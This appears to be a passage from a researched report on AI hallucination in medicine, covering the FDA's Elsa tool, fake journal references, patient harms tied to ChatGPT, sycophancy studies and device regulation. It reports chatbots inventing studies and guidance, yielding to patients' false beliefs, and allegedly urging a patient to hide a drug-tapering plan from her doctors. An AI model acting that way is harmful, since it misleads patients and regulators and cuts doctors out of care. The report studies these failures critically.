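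About a week later, an FDA reviewer described a similar problem with Elsa's handling of the agency's guidance documents, which tell companies what the FDA expects of them. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, the reviewer recalls that Elsa seemed to quote one of these documents, and that colleagues found the text believable enough to search the FDA network for it. The reviewer no longer uses Elsa to draft letters to drug companies that cite guidance. If a letter citing invented guidance went out unchecked, a company might spend money meeting an expectation the agency had never set.

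All these accounts are anonymous, and none includes an error rate. They are still credible, because two newsrooms heard similar complaints and language models are known to be bad at citing obscure documents without looking them up.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, replied that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied partly on "sources who have never even used the current version of Elsa". In that reply, the department did not deny that an earlier version had invented studies, though its defence of the current one may be fair. Makary told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and stressed that using Elsa was voluntary. A department spokesperson wrote to NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

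### What forced citation can and cannot prevent

Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, had given a much stronger assurance in June, a month before the CNN report. He told a conference that Elsa has to give citations when staff work on documents, and that "It can't hallucinate". He later clarified that this applied only when Elsa had to cite a document library, and that without one it "could hallucinate just like any other large language model", according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), an article from the professional society for regulatory affairs.

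The clarification is right about invented sources but still too strong about hallucination in general. Designs vary, but a strict system of forced citation works roughly like this:

1. Software divides the documents in the library into passages.
2. A search selects the passages that best match the user's question.
3. The model receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer that points to a passage for each claim.
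4. Software checks that every pointer leads to a real document in the library, and rejects any that does not.

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer asks which trials of a new drug found liver problems, and in how many patients. Without a library, the model might answer that a large 2021 trial found none, and name authors and a journal, even though the trial never took place. If the model has a library, the last step blocks this answer because the citation has no document to point to.

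The library holds reports on three trials, each of which gave the drug to 300 patients. The answer can still go wrong:

| Trial | Patients with liver problems, according to the report | Patients with liver problems, according to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 300 | 3 of 300 |
| B | 2 of 300 | 2 of 300 |
| C | 15 of 300 | not mentioned |
| Total | 29 of 900 (3.2%) | 5 of 600 (0.8%) |

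For trial A, the model took its figure from the placebo column instead of the correct column beside it. The citation leads to the correct page, so a reviewer will notice the mistake only by reading the table there. The report on trial C is a scanned image that the search could not read, so the model never received it. Every citation is genuine, but the risk shown to the reviewer is about a quarter of the real one.

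Checking the citations would expose the error in trial A but not the absence of trial C. To notice that trial C is missing, the reviewer needs a separate list of trials, such as the application's own index. Leaving out trial C is only an omission, but it becomes a hallucination if the answer adds that no other trial found liver problems. The retrieved passages can't establish that claim, because it depends on everything the search did not retrieve.

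One reviewer who spoke to Al-Faruque used Elsa in nearly ideal conditions, uploading test reports, asking about them and checking the answers. The reviewer was pleased with the results but still found "two minor mistakes", so supplying the right documents does not remove every error. CNN's sources also complained that Elsa misrepresented research as well as inventing studies.

The protection also depends on the library containing the relevant documents. The reviewer who spoke to NOTUS said that Elsa had no access to agency files because of concerns about patient privacy. NBC Palm Springs' *FDA's AI Tool for Drug Approval Faces Accuracy Concerns* (2025) reports that Elsa could not reach many documents that reviewers needed. Staff who did not upload the files themselves were using Elsa in the way that Walsh agreed could produce hallucinations.

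### Elsa 4.0 and its wider use

The agency has since tried to close that gap. On 6 May 2026 the FDA announced Elsa 4.0 and a platform called HALO, which combines more than 40 data systems. It also began connecting the two, so that staff can search agency data without uploading documents to each chat. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who worked on AI policy, told PharmaVoice that Elsa's design confines the model to databases of trusted information tailored to each part of the agency. That restriction should make invented sources rarer. Elsa 4.0 also converts scans into searchable text, which would have helped with trial C.

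Other new features could introduce errors. Elsa can now search the web, which exposes it to material that nobody at the FDA has vetted. It can also generate whole documents, and staff can build custom agents, so a mistake at an early step may affect several later steps before anyone reads the result. The FDA says that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and the use of outputs. As with AI scribes, such thorough checking would use up much of the time the tool saves.

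Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), writes that these changes could let a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant search earlier submissions, trial evidence and reports of device failures at the same time, which might bring useful devices to patients sooner. But Athni warns that an error in finding or combining data could spread through the whole review. Reviewers who rarely read the primary evidence may also gradually lose the skill to spot mistakes.

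Athni's article is a reasoned assessment, not a test, and it gives no error rate for Elsa 4.0. The complaints from 2025 can't provide one either, because they predate the FDA's switch from Claude to Google's Gemini as the underlying model. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises drug companies, says it is still unclear to what extent Elsa may invent citations or misrepresent findings.

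Use has grown quickly. Around 6,000 staff a week used Elsa in its first month, according to RAPS. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) reports that more than 70% of all staff were using it by December 2025. In April 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, testified that "over 90% of reviewers at FDA" were using AI, according to the Washington Examiner.

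These figures all come from the government and count users regardless of what they use the tool for. Makary said that month that reviewers mostly used Elsa as a checklist to see whether an application was complete, and that this had cut initial screening from 60 days to two minutes, according to RAPS's *Makary stresses urgency to approve new treatments quickly* (2026). A mistake in such a checklist will often do little harm, because a reviewer who later needs the missing document will notice its absence, but a mistake in a summary of side effects could do far more damage.

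Checking also requires staff, and the FDA is short of them. The government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and rehired only some of them. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Makary and Walsh, who gave most of the public assurances about Elsa, have both left. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice in July 2026 that it was unclear who now governed the agency's use of AI. The agency's leadership has since changed again, with Sara Brenner taking over as acting commissioner from Kyle Diamantas, who had led the agency temporarily since May (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

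### Invented references in a government report and in journals

In May 2025, before Elsa's launch, Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" commission published a report on public health. NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist and that it misrepresented many others, according to Slashdot's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. An AI tool may have caused these errors, but it isn't publicly known whether the commission used Elsa, which FDA reviewers were already testing in a pilot. Journalists could catch the errors because the report and its references were public, but they don't see FDA reviewers' working notes.

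Papers in medical journals also cite studies that do not exist. In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Their software looked up 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). That is only about one reference in 24,000, but the share of papers with fake references rose quickly. It went from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

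The true number is probably higher. The audit excluded the 23% of references that had no identification number from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers*. A study that does not exist has no PubMed number, so many fakes may have been among the excluded references. False alarms affect the count less. Topaz told a Chinese business newspaper that the system was 91% accurate (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*). This presumably means that human checkers confirmed 91% of the flagged references, because a 9% error rate across all 97 million would have produced millions of false alarms. If so, a few hundred of the 4,046 were genuine.

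The timing of the rise is consistent with chatbots causing it, since the steepest increase began in mid-2024 and papers take several months to appear after submission. But the audit does not prove that they did, and Topaz also mentioned other possible causes, including businesses that write papers for sale and changes in how journals review and index articles. Topaz, who studies AI, had started the project after a chatbot added a fake reference to one of his own commentaries. He had checked every citation but missed the fake one until a journal editor questioned it.

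Review articles, which summarise the research on a question, had 16.7 fake references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Guidelines for doctors often draw on these reviews. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

These papers show another limit of forced citation. Elsa could accurately summarise and correctly cite a real review article that relies on an invented trial, and no check on Elsa's own citations would reveal to the reviewer that the trial never took place.

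Journals are trying to stop such papers before publication. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, said that its journals screen references automatically and will reject a paper over inappropriate hallucinated citations, even after initially accepting it. But *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026) reports that she also said current tools can't reliably recognise the most realistic fakes. On 28 November, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". Even if that proves right for new papers, the fake references already in print will remain until journals correct them.

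### Whether Elsa has affected a drug decision

There is no public evidence that a false statement from Elsa has changed an approval, a rejection or a safety warning. Fakhouri doesn't believe the FDA uses the tool for final decisions, and Makary promised that "AI will not make an approval decision". According to Hogan Lovells, officials at a 2026 conference also said AI was not making regulatory decisions, though they would not rule it out in future.

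However, Elsa could influence a decision without making it, because a reviewer who weighs the evidence personally could still start from a summary that leaves out trial C. Walsh argued that several layers of staff look at everything the FDA sends out, but this helps only if later staff check the application itself instead of reading the first reviewer's account. Drug reviewers may also miss the AI's errors, as the emergency doctors in the previous section missed most of the abbreviations that the AI had expanded wrongly.

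To show that Elsa had affected a decision, an investigator would have to find a false statement in its output, trace it into the review and show that the decision would otherwise have been different. The investigator could start with the FDA's complete response letters, which tell a company why its product was not approved. BioSpace's *Calls for Leadership Stability and Rare Disease Follow-Through at FDA in 2026* reports that the agency has published many of these formerly confidential letters, so anyone can look up the studies and guidance they cite. A source that doesn't exist would be a strong warning sign, although a person or another AI tool could also have invented it.

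A misread table is much harder for outsiders to find, because most of the underlying data are confidential. The drug's maker has the data and good reason to complain if the FDA rejects the drug because of a misreading. But it may never learn of a misreading that makes the drug look safer than it is, and it has little reason to look for one. This second kind of error is the one that would endanger patients, and a lack of complaints from drug companies is only weak evidence that such errors aren't happening.

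The FDA itself could learn much more. If it keeps the questions reviewers ask Elsa and the answers they receive, auditors could compare them with the finished reviews. It could also run an experiment in which reviewers assess old applications with known safety problems, half of the reviewers using Elsa and half working without it, and count how many problems each group misses.

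## Patients who act on false medical advice from chatbots

Patients who ask a chatbot for medical advice at home usually lack the years of training that help doctors and drug reviewers spot a false answer, and they may act on it the same day. Dupré's *Not a Doctor* quotes OpenAI's estimate that "hundreds of millions of people" ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Doctors and families have linked a few serious illnesses and deaths to ChatGPT's answers, though it is often hard to establish what the answer was and whether it caused the harm.

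### The man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then bought sodium bromide online, used it instead of salt for three months, and developed bromism, or bromide poisoning.

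Dolan (2025) recounts in *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* that the man went to a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and did not mention taking any supplements at first. He soon began to hallucinate, and the hospital held him involuntarily in a psychiatric ward while staff consulted poison control, according to Psychiatric Times (2025).

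His blood tests appeared to show too much chloride, although he had spent three months avoiding it. El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025), which reproduces part of the report, gives a reading of 126 mmol/L against a normal range of 98 to 108. Many laboratory analysers count bromide as chloride, which inflates the reading. The same error distorted his anion gap, which is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels. His was −21, when it is normally positive. A direct test then found 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal.

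Bromism is bromide poisoning. The kidneys remove bromide slowly, so a small daily dose accumulates and disrupts the nervous system, causing confusion, paranoia and hallucinations. Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, and bromism accounted for nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. Few doctors today have seen a case. The hospital gave the man an antipsychotic drug and fluids to flush out the bromide, and he recovered over about three weeks.

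### What ChatGPT may have told him

The doctors never saw the conversation, and at least three explanations fit what they know. ChatGPT may have stated that sodium bromide is a safe substitute for salt in food, which would be a hallucination. It may have correctly said that bromide can replace chloride, as it can in some cleaning products, but failed to ask what the man wanted it for, which would be an omission. Or it may have explained that the swap was not for food, and the man misread it.

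Eichenberger and colleagues thought the swap of chloride for bromide that the patient had read about was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered. It gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, though a pharmacist almost certainly would have.

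Based on this test, the chatbot most likely gave the man an answer without context. But the test is weak evidence, because a model's answers vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next, and nobody knows what the man typed. The case shows that a chatbot's answer can contribute to a poisoning, but it isn't a documented hallucination.

OpenAI did not address the conversation itself. It referred Live Science to its terms, which state that its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition, according to *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that a spokesperson also said OpenAI's safety teams were working to reduce the risk and to train its products to suggest seeking professional advice.

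### The pastor's lawsuit and the cases with better records

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. His central allegation is that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

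According to the complaint, Winters spent months asking GPT-4o about symptoms such as dizziness and unstable blood pressure. It allegedly told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and to seek professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes (Quartz, 2026). In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers, Winters says that ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to something else for six weeks. His lawyers also allege that the chatbot appealed to his faith in ways that deepened his reliance on it. He wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, until independent auditors judge it safe.

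OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it in place of medical care. It added that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice in first case*. An OpenAI spokesperson also told CBS News that people commonly search the internet about their health (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026).

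Winters's suit, its allegations and OpenAI's response are public, but no court has yet tested whether the allegations are true. If the chat log contains the advice to wait for eight to ten more episodes, that advice would look like a hallucination, because it presents an invented threshold as a medical rule. Winters would still have to show that he would otherwise have gone to hospital sooner, and that doctors would have found the clots.

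The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer in Seattle who had severe epilepsy, is much better documented. *The New York Times* obtained her full ChatGPT history, more than 270,000 messages over three years, which includes a plan to cut her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 mg to zero within weeks, according to 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the investigation. When Wan asked whether she should go back on the drug and slow down, the chatbot told her to stay at zero the next day. Doctors called the plan unsafe and said it could trigger seizures, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026).

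The official cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors and interpreted warning signs as recovery. The log can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not whether the advice caused her death, because severe epilepsy carries a risk of sudden death even with treatment. Much of the advice was also bad judgement rather than false statement, though the alleged reassurance about her symptoms comes closer to a hallucination.

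*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) cites a clearer example of hallucination from another *New York Times* investigation. Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, refused his oncologist's treatment after an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication that the treatment would worsen. The AI cited a study and described it inaccurately. Riley's son contacted two of the study's authors, who contradicted the AI, but Riley did not agree to treatment until it was too late, and he died of his cancer.

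OpenAI responded to the Wan case by saying that it had retired the model involved and that its newer models are better. It responded similarly to a suit alleging that ChatGPT gave false information to a man who took an overdose, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Tests of newer models partly support this defence.

### When the question already contains a falsehood

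Patients often bring a mistaken belief to a chatbot. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), described in the first section, tested six models on patient cases that each contained an invented detail. HealthDay cites a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of answers, depending on the model and prompt. GPT-4o did best, at 53%, and a warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced its rate to 23%.

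A newer model did not automatically do better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that when members of the same team repeated the test on GPT-5, it accepted the invented detail in 65% of runs without a warning and 7.67% with one. GPT-5 could apparently recognise most of the inventions but often didn't question them without a warning, which few patients would think to add.

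Two 2026 studies tested more recent models. For *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) took 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and added a false sentence supporting a wrong answer. Average accuracy across 11 model set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models abandoned 18.5% of their correct answers when the false sentence appeared as the patient's own belief, and 69.5% when it appeared to come from an authority such as a clinical guideline.

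A patient's hunch may therefore do less damage than a false rule pasted from an official-looking website. Web search can help a model check such a rule. On the hardest set of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 81.5% of its correct answers without search and 16.1% with it. A smaller Gemini model still abandoned 40.7% with search.

Manoranjan and colleagues tested how nine models respond when a patient insists on a diagnosis. They gave the models 1,391 cases written in the first person and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. A simulated patient then repeated a belief three times without adding any medical information. The belief was sometimes a plausible but wrong disease and sometimes an invented one, such as "Avernex syndrome". The researchers counted any move towards the patient's belief as sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

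| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient proposed a plausible wrong disease | Adopted an invented disease as its leading diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna almost never adopted an invented disease as the main diagnosis, which is good news for ordinary users because they were the free versions of the two most popular chatbots at the time. Their results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 65%, because Omar and colleagues used a much stricter test, counting any elaboration on a false detail as a failure.

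On exam-style cases, each of the two models still lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy when the patient insisted on a plausible but wrong disease. They often switched to a third diagnosis that was neither their original one nor the patient's. Across all nine models, patients who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. Patients who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had dismissed persuaded the models in 43% of conversations, more than any other type of patient in the test.

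The simulated patients used more medical jargon than most people would, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. In MedMisBench, extra reasoning made the GPT and Claude models slightly harder to mislead but the Gemini models easier, so its effect on these results is hard to predict.

### A disease invented for the internet

A falsehood can also reach a model through its training data or a web search. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a condition of sore eyes and pink eyelids supposedly caused by screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints, papers that have not been peer reviewed, about it. The listed lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists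 Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were responses to questions that named the disease, but others were responses to questions about discoloured eyelids.

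In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania, the disease she invented, after ruling those out. The headline of *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, says that ChatGPT diagnosed it "to thousands", but neither Osmanovic Thunström nor Smithsonian gives such a count.

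As with Elsa and invented trials, grounding might not have prevented this, because a chatbot could have cited the fake paper accurately. A peer-reviewed article also cited the work, so any system that gave weight to journals would have treated the disease as more credible. The preprint server has since removed both papers.

### What happens when members of the public ask

Unlike these tests, a randomised experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 involved real people trying to work out what to do. Bean and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, ran it with 1,298 members of the British public. Participants read medical scenarios, ten in all, and had to identify a possible condition and choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

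Given the full scenario without a human user, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These participants chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important details, and the chatbots gave a mix of good and bad suggestions that laypeople struggled to tell apart.

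The three models are now old, and the participants were not ill. Newer chatbots may ask better questions. But a gap of 60 percentage points between the model alone and the person using it means a high score on a medical exam is a poor guide to how much a chatbot will help patients.

### Why patients are more exposed than clinicians

Patients are particularly poorly placed to catch errors, which raises the share of errors not caught in the harm formula from the first section. The emergency doctors who edited AI discharge documents caught most of the unsupported statements, partly because they had examined the children. The man who ate sodium bromide had no comparable knowledge to check the answer against. By the time his symptoms showed that something was wrong, he was too paranoid to interpret them.

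A nurse, a pharmacist or another doctor may see a false entry in a medical record before it affects treatment, but nobody else sees a patient's private conversation with a chatbot unless the patient shares it. A second opinion may also come too late, as it did when Riley's son and doctors tried to persuade him. If the allegation about Wan is correct, ChatGPT discouraged her from involving the person best placed to object.

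Hospitals can also log mistakes and learn from them, and some share reports through networks such as the one run by ECRI, a US non-profit organisation for patient safety. But a patient who waits too long at home may never connect the delay with a chatbot, or may be too embarrassed to mention it. The hospital doesn't see the conversation, and the company that has it usually doesn't learn what happened to the patient. The bromide case became known only because the man told his doctors about ChatGPT and they wrote a report.

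Researchers could fill part of this gap by following up with users. A possible model is *SymptomAI* (2026), which enrolled 40,000 Fitbit users, who could describe symptoms to an AI agent and then report a diagnosis. Such a study can compare advice with outcomes, although it would miss people too ill to respond.

### Benefits for people with poor access to care

For someone who can't afford a doctor or faces a long wait, the alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or no advice at all. The same error rate can therefore be unacceptable in one place and a large improvement in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people in each of two towns need urgent care, and that 40 in each town seek it after consulting a chatbot. If one town has good clinics and 45 people would have gone anyway, the chatbot does harm there, because five fewer people get care. If only 20 would have gone in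 the other town, 20 more people see a doctor.

There is good evidence that a well-designed chatbot can help people make better use of the care they have. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two agents designed to prepare people for an appointment, in a sample of 5,960 US adults. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the ordinary chatbot's and about as safe. The study measured how people felt right after the conversation, not whether their health improved. Every participant also had an upcoming appointment, where a clinician could check what the chatbot had told them.

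Even cautious advice can distort care. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports on a study that randomised access to a chatbot among patients booking appointments at a Chinese public hospital. It notes that safety training steers chatbots away from recommending medicines. Patients may therefore arrive wanting more tests and fewer drugs than they need.

The case is less certain for people without a doctor. They have the most to gain from good advice but are the least likely to have someone correct bad advice. Bean's results suggest that they can't count on a chatbot to outperform a web search. A chatbot also can't perform the scan that would reveal a clot in the lungs. It is likely to be most useful for recognising an emergency or understanding a diagnosis, and least useful as a replacement for an examination.

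### Why ECRI ranked chatbot misuse first

ECRI named the misuse of AI chatbots the top health technology hazard for 2026 because clinicians, patients and hospital staff increasingly rely on general-purpose chatbots that are not validated for health care or regulated as medical devices. It found that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. In one of its tests, a chatbot approved placing a surgical electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, where it could cause burns.

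The ranking reflects expert judgement about future risk, not a count of injuries. Scale is a large part of the argument. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. If one in 10,000 acted on a seriously false answer, that would affect 4,000 people a day, though the real rate is unknown. ECRI advises people to check a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source. This is hardest for people who turned to the chatbot because they couldn't reach one.

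## What health regulators require

Health regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia control how some AI products reach doctors and patients, and largely leave buyers to judge the others. The main test is whether a product is legally a medical device. Many AI scribes are not, even though they sometimes write false clinical facts into notes, because the legal definition is based on a product's intended purpose, not its error rate.

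### When software counts as a medical device

Under UK law, a computer program is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The maker's instructions, labels and advertising define that purpose. Using a language model or being used in a hospital does not determine whether a program is a medical device.

In July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and devices in the UK, applied this test to nine imaginary products in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. It concluded that a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a device, because writing up a visit is an administrative task. An identical scribe becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if a disclaimer appears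 elsewhere.

A hallucination does not by itself change a product's regulatory status. If an AI scribe adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, the MHRA treats this as an unintended output, not a new purpose. But it expects makers to reduce the risk of hallucination through product design before relying on warnings.

US law uses a similar definition but exempts some software that advises health professionals. The two systems therefore treat diagnostic assistants differently:

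| Product | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only writes up the consultation | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Summariser that only condenses existing records | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Assistant that suggests diagnoses to doctors | Device | Exempt if it passes four tests |
| General chatbot for the public | Depends on the maker's claims | Depends on the maker's claims; the exemption for professional software does not apply |

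The MHRA's examples are about voice products, so the UK entries for chatbots and for summarisers that work only from documents apply its reasoning to cases it does not discuss.

General chatbots are the hardest to classify. Whether one needs outside certification depends partly on how the company markets it. OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis helps keep ChatGPT outside the medical device rules. A company that advertised that its chatbot could identify a user's illness would have a much weaker case for being exempt. In the UK, even a tentative diagnosis may put a product aimed at the public in class IIa, which requires certification by an outside body.

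### The FDA's tests for software that advises clinicians

The FDA regulates devices as well as drugs. Congress created the exemption for professional software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. To be exempt, a program has to pass all four tests:

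- **Input:** it does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
- **Information:** it works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
- **Role:** it gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace that person's judgement.
- **Independent review:** the professional can check the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

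A program that reads a heart tracing is regulated as a medical device, while one that gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms can be exempt.

In 2026, the FDA's main change was to relax its approach to programs that offer only one recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the 2022 version seemed to require a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA still considers that such a program fails the role test, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program passes the other tests. It has not defined how a developer should decide that only one is appropriate. A model that hallucinates a finding could wrongly rule out every alternative, leaving the doctor with no competing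 diagnosis to prompt a second look.

A program can also count as a device if doctors have to act on its output quickly. The FDA's March industry briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), describes a program that predicts heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not plan to enforce the device rules against it. But if the program predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours, it would fail the independent review test, because a doctor would have too little time to consider other information. The FDA says that automation bias increases in such situations and can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss something because the software did not prompt them.

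*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises software developers, objects that the FDA supports this concern with only one article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. That is weak evidence, but the errors that doctors missed in the trial of AI-drafted discharge documents also support the concern. Editing a discharge document rarely involves an urgent treatment decision, so the problem probably extends well beyond the cases the FDA singles out.

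The independent review test is the FDA's best defence against hallucination in exempt software. The agency recommends that developers describe the underlying sources in plain language and show the most important information first. These practices should expose invented guidelines more reliably than inaccurate summaries of real ones.

The revised guidance leaves the status of much of the newest software uncertain. Covington notes that the FDA presented the guidance as focused on AI, yet it does not directly address AI. It also sets no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers that patients use. The status of AI scribes is clearer but not fully settled. The FDA has previously treated documentation help as administrative support, and the new guidance adds an example of a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis. The agency does not plan to enforce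 the device rules against that program as long as a professional reviews the result and the software does not analyse the scan itself.

### Drug applications and state laws

A separate FDA framework covers AI that drug companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency proposed seven steps for judging whether a model is credible enough for its job:

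1. State the question the model should help answer.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk, based on how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan tests that match the risk.
5. Carry out the tests.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the role.

Suppose a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. If the decision rests on the model alone, the risk is high because a mistake could be fatal, and the company needs strong evidence that the model works. If doctors also use an independent blood test, the decision depends less on the model and the risk is lower.

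The draft does not cover AI that only helps a company write its application, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A false sentence about a trial could affect all three, so the exclusion is safe only if someone checks the text. The framework also does not govern the FDA's own use of Elsa, because it applies to the evidence companies submit.

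US states have passed binding rules on disclosure and human oversight. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics and hospitals to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and explain how to reach a person. The requirement does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Reviewers often miss errors, so patients can still receive incorrect messages without the label.

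Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, though licensed therapists can still use it for administrative work. Unlike the Texas law, the Illinois ban does not depend on anyone noticing a false statement.

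### NHS England's warning and the MHRA's change of course

NHS England first published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. In June, its national chief clinical information officer warned in a letter that products which broke NHS standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. The letter ordered NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not comply, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*.

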